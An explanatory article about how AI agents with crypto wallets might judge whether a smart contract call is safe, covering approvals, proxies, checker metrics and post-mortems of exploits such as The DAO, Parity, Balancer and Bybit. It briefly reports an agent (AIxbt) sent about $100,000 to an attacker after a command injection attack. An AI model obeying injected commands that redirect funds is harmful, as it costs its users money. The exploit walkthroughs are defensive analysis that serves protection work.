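# Can AI agents judge the safety of adversarial code before acting on it?

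## What an agent has to decide before it calls a contract

A smart contract is a program stored at an address on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and keep in agreement. Anyone can call the program, and it can hold and move money. On Ethereum, a blockchain built to run such programs, anyone who can pay the fee can publish one, so a caller often knows nothing about the author. An AI agent is software in which a large language model plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools. Some agents now hold wallets, the cryptographic keys that authorise payments from an account, and must judge whether a stranger's program is safe before sending it money. An agent faces a similar choice when it installs a software package or an agent skill (a set of written instructions and scripts for a task).

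Developers give agents wallets because many of the tasks users set require payment. Marino and Juels (2025) describe the tools for this in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. Coinbase's AgentKit lets an agent manage a wallet and deploy contracts, and x402 is an open standard that websites use to charge agents in stablecoins, tokens whose price follows an ordinary currency. Agents are attractive for trading because they can watch prices and wallet movements continuously and act on them faster than a person could.

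How much a person still sees depends on the type of agent. Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort blockchain agents by what the user gives them. A conversational agent answers questions about balances and prices, and typically only reads the chain. An instruction-following agent turns a command to swap one token for another into a transaction, often with a confirmation step. A goal-directed agent plans a series of transactions towards an aim such as a higher yield. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agents in commerce, reserve the name "autonomous financial agent" for systems that do not need a person to approve each transaction. People set only goals and constraints at the highest of the survey's four levels of autonomy.

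The early losses that Marino and Juels report came from mistaken or manipulated payments, not misjudged contracts. An agent named Lobstar Wilde sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a tip of $100 in the token SOL. Another, AIxbt, sent an attacker about $100,000 worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, after a command injection attack. A bank can often reverse a payment to the wrong recipient, but a blockchain has no bank to do so. Algithami (2026) makes the same point in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, noting that a mistaken transaction can lose money for good, whereas a mistaken request to an ordinary web service, such as a weather site, returns wrong information.

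### What happens in a call

A call starts as a transaction, which is a signed instruction from an account. *Transactions*, a page on the Ethereum documentation site ethereum.org, lists its parts as the addresses of the sender and recipient, an amount of ether, a counter, limits on the fee, and a data field. The first four bytes of the data field select one of the contract's functions, and the rest hold the arguments. In the page's example, the field starts with the hexadecimal digits a9059cbb, which select a function called "transfer", and the arguments are a recipient's address and the number 990,206,452.

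Without a description of the contract's functions, a signer sees only the call's raw digits. The site calls this "blind signing". The ERC-7730 standard is meant to fix this. Developers publish a template, which the wallet uses to display the call in plain language before anyone signs.

The wallet then signs the transaction with its private key, which proves that the sender authorised exactly this instruction, and broadcasts it. The transaction waits with others in a public pool. Algithami points out that traders can profit by placing their own transactions just before or after one they see there. Later, a validator, one of the computers that maintain the ledger, puts the transaction into a block, and the contract runs.

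Each instruction uses gas, Ethereum's unit of computation. The sender pays for the gas and sets a limit on it. If the contract reaches the limit before it finishes, the network undoes all the contract's changes, but the sender still pays the fee.

While it runs, the contract may call other contracts, and those may call more. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Schneidewind, Scherer and Maffei, 2021), a review of tools that analyse Ethereum contracts, explains that these calls are hard to analyse because a contract can compute the address of the next contract during the run. Someone who reads the first contract therefore cannot always tell which one it will call. If an inner call fails, the network cancels that call's effects, but the contract that made it can carry on as though the call had succeeded.

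After the run, the network marks the block as "justified" and then "finalized". According to ethereum.org, only an attack costing many billions of dollars could change a finalized block.

### Approvals, upgrades and published source

Some calls do their damage later. Most tokens on Ethereum follow the interface specified in *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015). To let a contract collect its tokens, a wallet calls the token's "approve" function, naming a spender and a maximum amount. No tokens move at that moment, but the spender can then call "transferFrom" repeatedly until it has used up the amount, without another signature from the wallet. If an agent approves 1,000 tokens but trades only 100, the spender can still take the other 900 unless the agent overwrites the approval with a new amount.

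The code that runs when an agent calls an address can also change. Marino and Juels describe deployed code as unalterable, which is normally true of the code stored at any one address. *Upgrading smart contracts*, on ethereum.org, describes how developers get around this. Users call a fixed contract, the proxy, which holds the data and the money but hardly any logic. The proxy stores the address of a second contract and runs that contract's code on its own data. To upgrade, the administrator replaces the stored address, and the same call to the proxy then runs different code. Honest projects use this to fix mistakes, but callers have to trust whoever controls the upgrade unless the contract imposes a timelock, a delay between announcing a change and applying it that gives users time to leave.

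A third complication is that an agent may not have a contract's source code to read. The chain stores bytecode, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces from source code, and developers may or may not publish the source. *Verifying smart contracts*, also on ethereum.org, explains how a block explorer (a website for searching the chain) checks published source code. The explorer recompiles it with the same settings and compares the result with the bytecode at the contract's address. If the two match, the explorer labels the source "verified".

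"Verified" means that the published source code corresponds to the compiled program, not that the program is correct or honest. Comments and variable names don't affect the compiled instructions, so a dishonest author can publish misleading ones and still get a match. A full match also compares a fingerprint of the source files, which the compiler appends to the bytecode, and so detects comments or names that were changed after compilation. Etherscan, the most widely used explorer, does not compare the fingerprint, and ethereum.org describes partial matches, which skip this check, as the usual practice. An agent that reads comments should therefore treat them as the author's claims.

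### Vulnerable code and malicious code

Code can be vulnerable, meaning it contains a mistake that a third party can exploit, or malicious, meaning its author wrote it to harm whoever calls or runs it. *eThor* (2020), which presents an analysis tool for Ethereum bytecode, mentions both bugs that can have catastrophic financial consequences and the many deployed contracts that are intentionally fraudulent.

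A developer who leaves a vulnerability in a contract by mistake does not know to hide it, so a tool trained or programmed on past mistakes has a fair chance of recognising it. A fraudster can run the same public tools before publishing and keep changing the code until they raise no alarm. A malicious contract also doesn't need to contain a mistake. A function that lets the owner withdraw every deposit may be an emergency exit or a means of theft, and the instructions are identical in both cases. To tell them apart, an agent needs evidence from outside the code, such as who the owner is and what the project told its depositors.

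### The auditor's question and the caller's question

Schneidewind and colleagues name two groups who need analysis tools: developers who want to check their own contracts before uploading them, and users who want to know whether an existing contract is fraudulent. Most tools and audits serve the developers. An auditor looks for all the flaws in a system, across all users and sequences of calls. A caller needs to know whether a particular call, with its arguments, is safe for a particular wallet now. A workable definition is that a call is safe if, in every chain state in which it might execute, it costs the wallet no more than its owner agreed to, including later losses through any permission or deposit the call leaves behind.

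A flawed contract can pass that test. The sample program in ethereum.org's *Introduction to smart contracts* is a vending machine that sells cupcakes at one ether each. It has functions for restocking and buying but none for withdrawing the ether it earns, which stays locked inside. An auditor would report this as a serious flaw, but a buyer who sends one ether for one cupcake still gets the cupcake. If the machine sells out first, the purchase fails and the buyer loses only the transaction fee. The arguments still matter, because the program accepts any payment of at least the price and gives no change. A buyer who sends five ether for one cupcake loses four.

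An agent can also lose its tokens through a contract whose code is correct, just by approving the wrong spender. For example, a token contract might follow the ERC-20 specification exactly and give an auditor nothing to report. If an agent calls its "approve" function with a thief's address as the spender and the agent's whole balance as the amount, the contract records the permission, as the specification requires, and then lets the thief transfer the tokens out.

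Within the contract itself, a caller may need to judge only a single function with a single set of arguments, which is less than an auditor examines. But the caller must also consider the other contracts that the call reaches, the administrators who can replace code, and the wallet's permissions, so an audit report covers only part of what the caller needs to know.

### Measuring a checker

Any checker's verdicts fall into four groups once the truth is known. As a made-up example, suppose a checker examines 1,000 proposed calls, of which 50 are unsafe.

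| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe call | 45 (true positives, TP) | 5 (false negatives, FN) | 50 |
| Safe call | 95 (false positives, FP) | 855 (true negatives, TN) | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Three measures follow from the table.

- Recall is the share of unsafe calls that the checker flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 45/50 = 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe calls that it wrongly flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 95/950 = 10%.
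- Precision is the share of its flags that are right: TP / (TP + FP) = 45/140, or about 32%.

Recall alone proves little, because a checker that flags everything reaches 100%. Precision depends on how common unsafe calls are in the test. If 500 of the 1,000 calls were unsafe, the checker, with the same recall and false positive rate, would raise 450 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, and its precision would be 90%. Researchers often build test sets in which half the items are unsafe, and precision measured on such a set does not apply to an agent that mostly meets safe calls.

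In program analysis, a tool is sound if it has no false negatives and complete if it has no false positives, as Schneidewind and colleagues define the terms. A sound tool therefore has 100% recall for the property it checks, but that property may cover only part of what could harm a caller.

### Why a checker needs a third answer

No tool can be both sound and complete for all programs. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem covers properties of a program's behavior, rather than its text, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no procedure gives the right yes or no answer for every program.

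No procedure can always tell whether a program will ever take its caller's tokens. For any program P that leaves the tokens alone, we can write a new program that runs P to the end and then takes the tokens. The new program takes the tokens if and only if P finishes, so a procedure that could always tell whether a program takes the tokens could also tell whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do that for every program.

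The theorem does not rule out proving that one particular contract is safe, and it does not cover sufficiently restricted languages. *Online Detection of Effectively Callback Free Objects with Applications to Smart Contracts* (2018) examines, for example, whether a contract can be pushed into a new outcome when another contract calls back into it before the first call has ended. This question is undecidable in an unrestricted language but decidable when the program's local state is finite, because any harmful execution with deeply nested calls has a counterpart at depth two.

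The strict impossibility does not apply to Ethereum contracts, because none of them can run forever. *Termination of Ethereum's Smart Contracts*, by Genet, Jensen and Sauvage, gives a machine-checked proof that the gas mechanism ends every execution, whatever the code. *EIP-7825* (Rebuffo and Wahrstätter, 2024) proposed a fixed limit of 16,777,216 gas per transaction, which took effect with an upgrade that Tatum, a blockchain infrastructure company, dates to 3 December 2025. An addition uses 3 gas, so a single transaction can perform fewer than 5.6 million additions. If an agent knew the exact state in which its call would execute, it could run the call on a copy of that state and observe the immediate effects.

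The agent does not know what state the contract will be in when its call runs. Other people's transactions may land first, and *HoRStify* (2023), a paper on analysing Ethereum bytecode, stresses that a contract runs in a potentially hostile environment that can interact with it and even influence when it runs. An attacker can also spread a plan over many transactions, each below the ceiling. To give a guarantee, a checker has to cover every state that might arise, and there are too many to list. Wesley, Christakis and colleagues (2021) give a conservative count in *Compositional Verification of Smart Contracts Through Communication Abstraction (Extended)*. Ethereum has 2^160 possible addresses, so a contract that stores a single bit for each has 2^(2^160) possible states, a number with roughly 4 × 10^47 digits.

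Sound tools avoid checking every case individually by reasoning about a simplified model that includes everything the real contract can do and some things it cannot. If nothing in the model causes harm, the contract is safe, but any harm found may be real or may come from the simplification. For example, Wesley and colleagues try to prove that the active bids in an auction contract always add up to at least the leading bid. Their first model assumes only that no bid exceeds the leading one. In that model, a user can place a bid of 10 and then withdraw a bid of 5 that was never made, which leaves a total of 5 against a leading bid of 10. The real contract cannot reach that state, so the failed proof did not show that the property was false. The proof succeeds with a more exact assumption about the bids.

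A checker needs a third answer, "undetermined", for contracts it can't show to be either safe or unsafe. Securify, one of the tools that Schneidewind and colleagues review, is designed to allow for this. It uses one set of patterns meant to prove that a contract has a property and another meant to show that the contract violates it, so a contract may match neither.

When a checker can't determine whether a call is safe, the agent must still either send the transaction or hold it back, and its choice can change the checker's score more than the analysis itself does. Suppose a sound checker analyzes the same 1,000 calls, proves 700 safe, shows 30 to be unsafe, and leaves 270 undetermined. Of those 270, 20 are unsafe. An agent that refuses all 270 has a recall of 100% but wrongly refuses 250 of the 950 safe calls, a false positive rate of 26%. If it sends all 270, its false positive rate falls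 to zero and its recall falls to 60%.

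## What the record of exploits tells a checker to look for

An agent that cannot prove a contract safe can still compare it with contracts that thieves have already emptied. Most publicly recorded exploits involve decentralised finance (DeFi), in which people use contracts to lend, borrow and trade tokens without a bank or broker. Several groups keep lists of these exploits, but the lists differ in what they count, and some are years out of date.

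### The catalogues

The SWC Registry lists types of mistake rather than incidents. Developers, auditors and researchers at the security firm Consensys Diligence modeled it on the Common Weakness Enumeration, a numbered list of weaknesses in ordinary software. *All smart contract security issues in one place* (Consensys Diligence, 2019) explains that the code behind a weakness varies between contracts while the type stays the same, so it helps to have a shared name and remedy for each type. According to the project's front page, *Smart Contract Weakness Classification Registry* (SmartContractSecurity, 2018), the list is not actively maintained and has gained no entries since 2020. The page refers readers to two newer documents, including the EthTrust specification, which covers code written in Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts. Researchers still label their data with SWC numbers,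 but a tool that covers every SWC class may miss types of mistake discovered since 2020.

The Smart Contract Top 10 from OWASP (2026), a non-profit project on software security, ranks ten classes of flaw, starting with access control, business logic and manipulated prices. The ranking is a forecast for 2026 based on incidents from 2025 and a survey of practitioners. The security company CredShields led the analysis of the incidents, according to CyberNewswire (2026). The audit firm Zealynx reports that the data cover 122 incidents and about $905 million in losses through contract code alone. A separate OWASP list covers attacks that do not go through a contract's code.

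DeFiHackLabs, started by a developer who goes by SunSec, is a collection of programs that replay past attacks on a copy of the chain as it stood just before each one. A developer can therefore test a checker on the contract as it was then, with the same money and permissions. An older copy of DeFiHackLabs' *DeFi Hacks Reproduce* contains 572 incidents, and Starlog, a site that reviews software projects, counts 687 in a later copy. OWASP's *DeFi Hack Labs*, a directory entry for the project, dates the most recent contribution to 20 May 2026.

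The security company BlockSec maintains *A curated database of blockchain attack incidents with losses over $100K*. The entries come from the company's own monitoring product, and BlockSec delays publishing them to prevent misuse. In an article on the hacks of 2023, BlockSec explains that it counts only exploited vulnerabilities, which excludes losses from poorly secured keys and "rug pulls", in which a project's own team steals the deposits. Academic surveys of DeFi attacks often classify incidents more carefully, but they normally aren't updated after the research ends.

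### Reentrancy

Reentrancy is a mistake in the order of a contract's steps. Suppose a contract holds deposits for many users and its records show 10 ether for one of them. When that user withdraws, the contract checks the record, sends 10 ether, and then sets the record to zero. If the user is itself a contract, receiving the ether triggers its code, which can request another withdrawal. The first withdrawal has not yet set the record to zero, so the contract pays again. This can go on until the gas or the money runs out. A contract that sets the record to zero before paying would refuse the second request.

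The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a contract on Ethereum. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a mistake of this kind to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, from its investors. The warning sign, a payment made before the update, was visible in the published source code, and programmers had publicly discussed the general problem days earlier. Most of Ethereum's users agreed to change the ledger so that the investors could recover their ether, while a minority kept the unchanged ledger as a separate chain, Ethereum Classic. Ethereum has not reversed a theft in this way since.

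Reentrancy fell from fifth place in OWASP's 2025 list to eighth in 2026. Darkwave, an anonymous security site, attributes the fall to the growth of other kinds of attack, not to a solution. It describes two variants that are harder to see than The DAO's mistake. In one, the attacker re-enters through a different function of the same contract. In the other, which involves no repeated withdrawal, a second project reads a briefly incorrect value from a contract that is halfway through an update, and acts on it. A checker can miss the first variant if it looks at one function at a time, and the second if it looks at only one contract.

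### Missing access control

Some functions, such as those that create tokens or replace code, are meant only for a contract's owner. *AChecker* (Ghaleb, Rubin and Pattabiraman) points out that Solidity was not designed around permissions, so each developer has to write the checks on who may call each function. If a developer forgets a check, anyone can call the function.

In July 2017 an attacker took about 153,000 ether, then worth some $30 million, from three multisig wallets built on code by the company Parity. Multisig wallets are contracts that pay out only when several owners approve. The function that set the owners did not check who was calling it, so a stranger could take over a wallet. In November someone took control of a shared contract that Parity's newer wallets depended on and destroyed it, permanently freezing more than 500,000 ether. In both cases, the warning sign was a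 function that let a stranger change the owner.

Darkwave attributes about $220 million of the losses in OWASP's 2025 figures to 30 access-control incidents, and Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* reports a $5.9 million loss at Trusted Volumes through an access-control flaw. A trial run of the caller's own transaction would not normally reveal such a flaw, because the contract behaves correctly for the caller until a stranger uses the open function. An agent's own wallet may also be a contract, and Darkwave notes that a wallet contract that accepts signatures it should reject lets an attacker act in its owner's name.

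### Manipulated prices

A contract that lends money against collateral gets the collateral's price from an "oracle", which is any source that supplies outside facts to contracts. Some developers use the current price in a trading pool, but a single large trade can move that price.

If a pool holds 1,000 A tokens and 1,000 B tokens and follows the common rule that the product of the two amounts stays constant, one A is worth one B. A trader who adds 1,000 B can take out 500 A, because the remaining 500 A times 2,000 B equals 1,000 × 1,000. The pool's price is then four B for each A, and a lender that reads it at that moment values A tokens at four times their price before the trade. The trader doesn't need to own the 1,000 B, because a flash loan lets anyone borrow a large sum without collateral. If the borrower doesn't repay the loan within the same transaction, the whole transaction fails.

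In October 2022 a trader took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. He drove up the price of the platform's own token and borrowed other people's deposits against it. He later returned part of the money. The platform accepted a token that few people traded as collateral, which anyone could have seen beforehand. A checker can look for this weakness by finding where a contract gets its prices and how much money it would take to move them. Darkwave recommends averaging prices over a longer period and using several independent sources, since both make manipulation more expensive.

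The depositors lose money in such cases, but a caller can also lose money to a bad price when nobody attacks the contract. BBHGuild's *2026 Incidents* includes a user who swapped a large sum in a pool that held too few tokens, without setting a minimum amount to receive. Nearly all the money went to the pool's depositors or to trading bots. Checking the arguments of the call would have helped him, unlike auditing the contract.

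### Overflow at Truebit

A contract stores each number in a fixed number of bits. When a result is too large to fit, it wraps round to a small one. For example, an 8-bit number can be at most 255, so 250 + 10 gives 4. Since version 0.8.0, Solidity has cancelled the transaction by default when this happens. Older contracts lack this protection unless their developers added it.

Truebit, a project that sold its own token through a contract, lost about $26.6 million on 8 January 2026. According to CertiK's *Truebit Incident Analysis*, an overflow let the attacker obtain new tokens for free and exchange them for 8,535 ether. The ether came out of the pool that bought tokens back, so the remaining holders' tokens lost their backing. The contract was five years old and its developers had never published the source code, as the security company Halborn notes.

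Both facts were visible to anyone who looked up the address. Developers now routinely check new contracts for overflows, DL News reports, but this doesn't protect contracts already on the chain. Five years without a theft is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, because some developers quoted by DL News think attackers now use AI to search old contracts for flaws. Attackers don't need published source code, since they can work from the bytecode.

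### Rounding at Balancer

Balancer is an exchange where traders swap tokens with pools that other users fund. On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $120 million from Balancer and from projects that had copied its code, according to Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) of the security company OpenZeppelin. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the theft at over $125 million, of which about $45 million was recovered. Berachain, an affected blockchain, recovered $12.8 million by changing its ledger, according to AMBCrypto. The pools' depositors bore the loss. Deposits in Balancer then fell from $443 million to $186 million, a drop of about twice the amount stolen.

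Ethereum contracts calculate in whole numbers and have to round fractions. When a trader asked for a certain amount of a token, some pools first converted that amount at an exchange rate. The code rounded the result down, so the pool charged for slightly less than it gave. Brener and colleagues give the example of 17 units at a rate of about 1.058. The exact result is 17.99, but the contract uses 17, which is 5.5% too low. An error of less than one unit makes no difference in a normal trade of perhaps 17 quintillion units. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that the attackers could reduce a pool's holdings until the error mattered.

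The developers acknowledged in a code comment that the rounding did not always go in the right direction, but wrote that "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal". In a fuller version of the comment, they added that an error would arise only if another contract overrode (replaced) the function that supplied the conversion factor. In July 2021 they added a type of pool that overrode that function, and two more followed in September.

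Four audit firms examined parts of this code over the years. Accounts by Brener and colleagues, Certora, and Trail of Bits (*Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*, 2025) describe what three of the firms covered.

| Date | Firm | What it examined | Relation to the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2021 | OpenZeppelin | The first pools and the central vault | Rounding function present, but no pool yet used an exchange rate |
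| April 2021 | Trail of Bits | An early version of Balancer v2 | Flaw not yet present; the firm found similar ones |
| August–September 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Changes to one pool type and its mathematics | The pool type later robbed joined the code ten days after the audit |
| October 2021 | Trail of Bits | Another new pool type, Linear Pools | Reported the rounding problem, with "undetermined severity" |
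| September 2022 | Trail of Bits | The pool type later robbed | Mathematics library outside the agreed scope |
| 2022 | Certora | Stable pools, by manual review and formal verification | Proved two properties that did not concern rounding |

Certora's part included formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property in every execution the model covers. The firm proved that users' shares in a pool never add up to more than the recorded total, and that the pool cannot issue new shares unless its assets grow. Neither property limits what a trader can gain from a series of swaps. Certora also replaced the pool's mathematics with a simpler version to make the proofs manageable, and it now says this can hide small rounding errors. In hindsight, it would have tried to prove that nobody can swap one token for another and back at a profit.

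Balancer had passed several audits and a formal verification, and one of the auditors had reported the problem in a related type of pool. An agent that treats "audited" as a yes-or-no fact would have counted these reviews in Balancer's favour. To learn anything from an audit, an agent has to check which version and files the auditors read, compare them with the code deployed at the address, and find out what happened to the findings left open.

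The record of past exploits would have given a more useful warning, but only from 2023. In 2021, rounding errors were not a common cause of large thefts, and Trail of Bits says the industry did not consider them a significant risk. In 2023, attackers used a rounding flaw to empty the lending project Hundred Finance. The same flaw led to thefts from several other projects, including Sonne Finance in 2024. An agent that reviewed Balancer after those thefts would have had good reason to take an open finding about rounding seriously.

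### Signers who approve something other than what they see

In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. *Crypto Thefts Surpass 2024 Numbers Thanks to ByBit Hack* (PYMNTS, 2025), citing the analytics firm Chainalysis, describes it as the largest single crypto theft. Bybit kept the money in a multisig wallet and prepared payments on a website made by the company Safe. The attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered the site. Bybit's staff approved what looked like a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. The wallet contract had no flaw, and Trail of Bits classed the theft as a failure of operational security.

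Bybit was the caller in this case, and it lost the contents of its own wallet through a call it had approved. The warning sign was in the transaction's data, which contained an instruction to run code from an unfamiliar contract instead of the ordinary transfer shown on the display. A signer who decoded the data independently could have noticed the mismatch. When a website or tool gives an agent a ready-made transaction and a description of it, the agent has to work out from the data what the transaction does, and use the description only to check whether the two agree.

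### The largest thefts of early 2026

By the security firm Blockaid's count, two thefts in April 2026 account for more than half of the money stolen in the first half of the year. KelpDAO, which issues a token backed by ether, lost $292 million on 18 April. Its tokens could move between blockchains over a bridge, a system that locks tokens on one chain and releases matching ones on another. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) reports that the contract worked as its developers had designed it. It released tokens when it received a message approved by a single outside verifier, which the attackers had compromised.

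Drift, a trading platform on Solana, lost about $285 million when attackers took over its governing multisig, according to BlockSec. Blockaid, quoted in The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026), describes a pattern in which attackers approach people on LinkedIn and eventually reach a multisig's signers. In the third major DeFi incident that BlockSec lists for April, Rhea Finance lost about $18.4 million through a flaw in its margin-trading logic.

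A check limited to mistakes in the contract would have passed KelpDAO. A broader check could have flagged it, because the number of verifiers was a public setting. An outsider could see that a few signers controlled Drift, but not that somebody was deceiving them.

### How much of the loss comes from contract code

Flaws in code account for a minority of the money lost. Chainalysis counted more than $3.4 billion in stolen cryptocurrency in 2025 and attributed about 59% of it to North Korea, according to Fortune (2025). The $905 million in contract losses that OWASP's list is based on is about 27% of the $3.4 billion. This comparison is rough because the two organisations collected their figures differently.

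Without the $1.5 billion taken from Bybit, contract code would account for nearly half of the money lost in 2025. According to figures from the exchange MEXC, 91 attacks on DeFi projects took about $621 million, or $7 million each on average, while nine attacks on centralised exchanges took about $1.77 billion, or nearly $200 million each.

The first half of 2026 looks similar. Unchained reports Blockaid's estimate that 74% of the stolen funds, about $789 million, were taken through compromised keys, signers, bridges and other infrastructure. That leaves about $277 million for contract exploits and everything else. Two of the infrastructure thefts, from KelpDAO and Drift, were each larger than that, and without them the infrastructure share would fall to about 43%. Estimates of the total also vary. Blockaid counted 212 incidents and more than $1 billion in losses. The Block quotes $972 million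 in 207 incidents from the bug-bounty company Immunefi, and $935 million in 87 incidents from the audit firm QuillAudits, which counted only DeFi.

Ranking by number of incidents reverses the order. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* finds that exploits of contract code made up the overwhelming majority of incidents in the first half of 2026 but only a small share of the value. Code is less often the cause of the largest thefts than of the typical one. Halborn's list of the 100 largest DeFi hacks, quoted in slides from an OWASP meeting, attributes 42.5% of them to on-chain causes, which include price manipulation and rug pulls as well as flawed code.

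An agent with a modest balance is more likely to meet the typical case than to guard a billion-dollar wallet, so the number of incidents is probably the better guide to what it will face. But most of these contract exploits cost depositors or projects their money. An agent that makes a single swap and leaves no deposit or approval behind has little exposure to a later theft from the pool. If it deposits tokens to earn interest, it shares the risk with every other depositor for as long as the tokens stay there, and a check on the day of the deposit covers only part of that time.

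### What the record leaves out

The catalogues include only attacks that were carried out and noticed. They omit flaws that nobody has found yet and flaws that auditors removed before release. An agent also can't use the catalogues to calculate how likely a contract is to be robbed, because they include the contracts that were robbed but not the many that have held money safely.

Losses to individual callers are especially hard to find. BlockSec leaves out incidents with losses below $100,000, so a contract that took $500 from each of a thousand agents in separate incidents would not appear. It also excludes rug pulls, and with them some of the cases in which the contract's author was the thief. Contracts built to trap their callers are a large part of the malicious code an agent may meet, so a checker designed around such an archive will be less prepared for fraud than for mistakes in honestly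 written code.

The labels also overlap. OWASP's arithmetic class covers rounding errors in exchange pools, which fits the Balancer theft, but BlockSec describes the root cause of that theft as price manipulation made possible by lost precision. Both descriptions are accurate. OWASP gives flash loans their own class, although Darkwave points out that they create no new type of mistake and only make existing ones profitable on a larger scale. A checker could therefore find the right line of code and still be marked wrong for naming a different class.

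The catalogues and post-mortems also complicate tests of AI models, because they are on the public web and may be in the training data. A model's answer about Balancer's code may come from reports of the theft rather than from analysis of the code. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) raises this problem about a benchmark that OpenAI and two partners built from audit reports. About 36 of the benchmark's 40 code repositories dated from before August 2025, early enough that the reports could have been in the training data of many of the tested models. Peng and colleagues therefore collected 22 thefts from after mid-February 2026, partly from BlockSec's archive, and tested only models released before those thefts.

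Such a set stays fresh only until developers train the next models. Peng and colleagues also included only cases with public or reconstructable source code, a single serious flaw, and an attack they could reproduce. The theft from KelpDAO would not qualify, because its contract had no flaw.

Remembering past exploits has some practical value because developers copy one another's contracts. The attack on Balancer, for example, also hit projects that had reused its code. An agent that recognises a copied flaw from an old post-mortem has good reason to refuse the call, even if it could not have found the flaw itself. But its score on well-known cases is weak evidence of how well it will judge a contract nobody has written about.

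## Which code will run, who controls it, and whether it is a trap

Before an agent can compare a contract with past exploits, it has to know which code its call will run. It can't tell this from the address alone. The code may sit at a second address or call contracts that other people control, and the contract's owner may be able to change the rules after the agent has paid. The agent can look up most of this in public data before it analyses the code itself. It can then ask whether someone wrote the contract as a trap.

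### From the address to the code

An agent starts by asking an Ethereum node, a computer that keeps a copy of the chain, for the code stored at the address. If the address has no code, a call to it still succeeds and transfers any ether attached, so an agent can pay a stranger's account and record a purchase that never happened.

Even if there is code at an address, it may be the wrong contract. Anyone can publish a token under the name and symbol of a well-known one, and the same address can hold different programs on different blockchains. The agent can't tell from the code whether this is the contract the user meant, so it has to get the address from a source it has reason to trust, such as the project's own documentation.

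The code at the address may also be a proxy, which runs code stored elsewhere. Many proxies follow a convention called ERC-1967, which specifies where a proxy stores the address of the code it runs. The agent can read that address and repeat its checks on the code there. If a proxy doesn't follow the convention, the agent can run the call on a copy of the chain and note which contracts' code it executes.

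It is a bad sign at this stage if the check finds a second address with no published source, or an administrator who can replace the code with a single key and no delay. *From Viral to Void* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026), a study of fraud in meme coins (tokens that trade mainly on social-media attention), describes project teams that use a proxy to secretly swap the working code for a malicious version. A multisig administrator and a timelock of several days are better signs. Even then, the agent learns only which code runs now, and the administrator may replace it between the check and the call. The timelock protects depositors only if they watch for announcements.

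### Contracts without published source

When the explorer has no verified source, the agent has only the bytecode and the approximate source code that a decompiler can reconstruct from it. Some developers withhold the source for an honest reason, such as protecting a trading strategy, but withholding it no longer keeps attackers away. Crowdfund Insider reports that AI tools can now sort through thousands of contracts automatically, where such work once took an expert days. Outside researchers also seldom read unpublished code, and bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, often exclude it. The January 2026 theft from Truebit exploited a contract whose source was unpublished.

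Verified contracts still account for most of the money lost. Crowdfund Insider puts total DeFi losses over the same period at more than $1 billion across dozens of incidents, mostly involving contracts with published source. Verified contracts probably also hold most of the money, so these losses don't show that they are riskier.

Published source is even weaker evidence when the author is dishonest. *RPHunter* (Hao Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,048 rug pulls from before May 2024 and discarded only 131 because their source was missing. Buyers could therefore have read the source code of seven out of eight of these frauds. The true share may be lower, since the security companies that compile such lists can investigate contracts with published source more easily. Verification services have also had flaws, some of which could have let a fraudster display harmless source for a contract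 with a backdoor.

An agent can reasonably refuse to deal with an unverified contract, or limit the amount it sends to one. If the source is available, the agent can read it but doesn't yet have a reason to trust it.

### The contracts behind the contract

A simple swap may involve a pool, two tokens, a price oracle and a contract that routes the trade. The agent lists the addresses it finds in the code and in the contract's stored data, adds those that a trial run reaches, and looks up each one in the same way.

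The main concern is a dependency that the owner can replace. Hao Wu and colleagues found rug-pull tokens that kept their transfer logic in a separate contract, supposedly to make the code reusable. The owner controlled that contract and could replace it with another. Such a token is upgradeable in practice, but a check for proxies would not detect this.

No such list is certain to be complete, because a contract can compute an address while it runs, and a trial run covers only the path taken in one state of the chain. Tests of detectors may also leave out contracts whose harmful code sits in another contract, often one without available source. *TRAPHUNTER* (Yin Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed them from its test set for this reason, so its results, discussed below, apply only to traps in a token's own code.

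### What the owner can change

Song and colleagues describe what a dishonest team can do with the functions that a token reserves for its owner. The team can raise the fee on each trade to 100% and so take everything a trader sends. It can mint, or create, any number of new tokens and sell them until the price collapses. It can also blacklist holders, which stops them from selling. In other tokens that Hao Wu and colleagues examined, the owner could limit how much holders sold and when, or edit their balances directly.

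Honest projects keep some of these powers too. Stablecoin issuers, for example, freeze stolen tokens, and a pause function can stop a theft in progress. A caller therefore needs to know the worst outcome that each power allows. *Detecting Malicious Intents in Smart Contracts with Pre-trained Programming Language Models* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes part of a real contract whose owner can change the fees, but the code requires the total to stay below a quarter of the trade. If the contract charged the maximum on both purchase and sale, an agent that bought tokens for $100 and sold them at the same price would get back just over $56. That is a large loss, but the agent can calculate it in advance. Another function in the contract lets the owner close trading at any time and for any length of time, so the agent could lose the whole $100.

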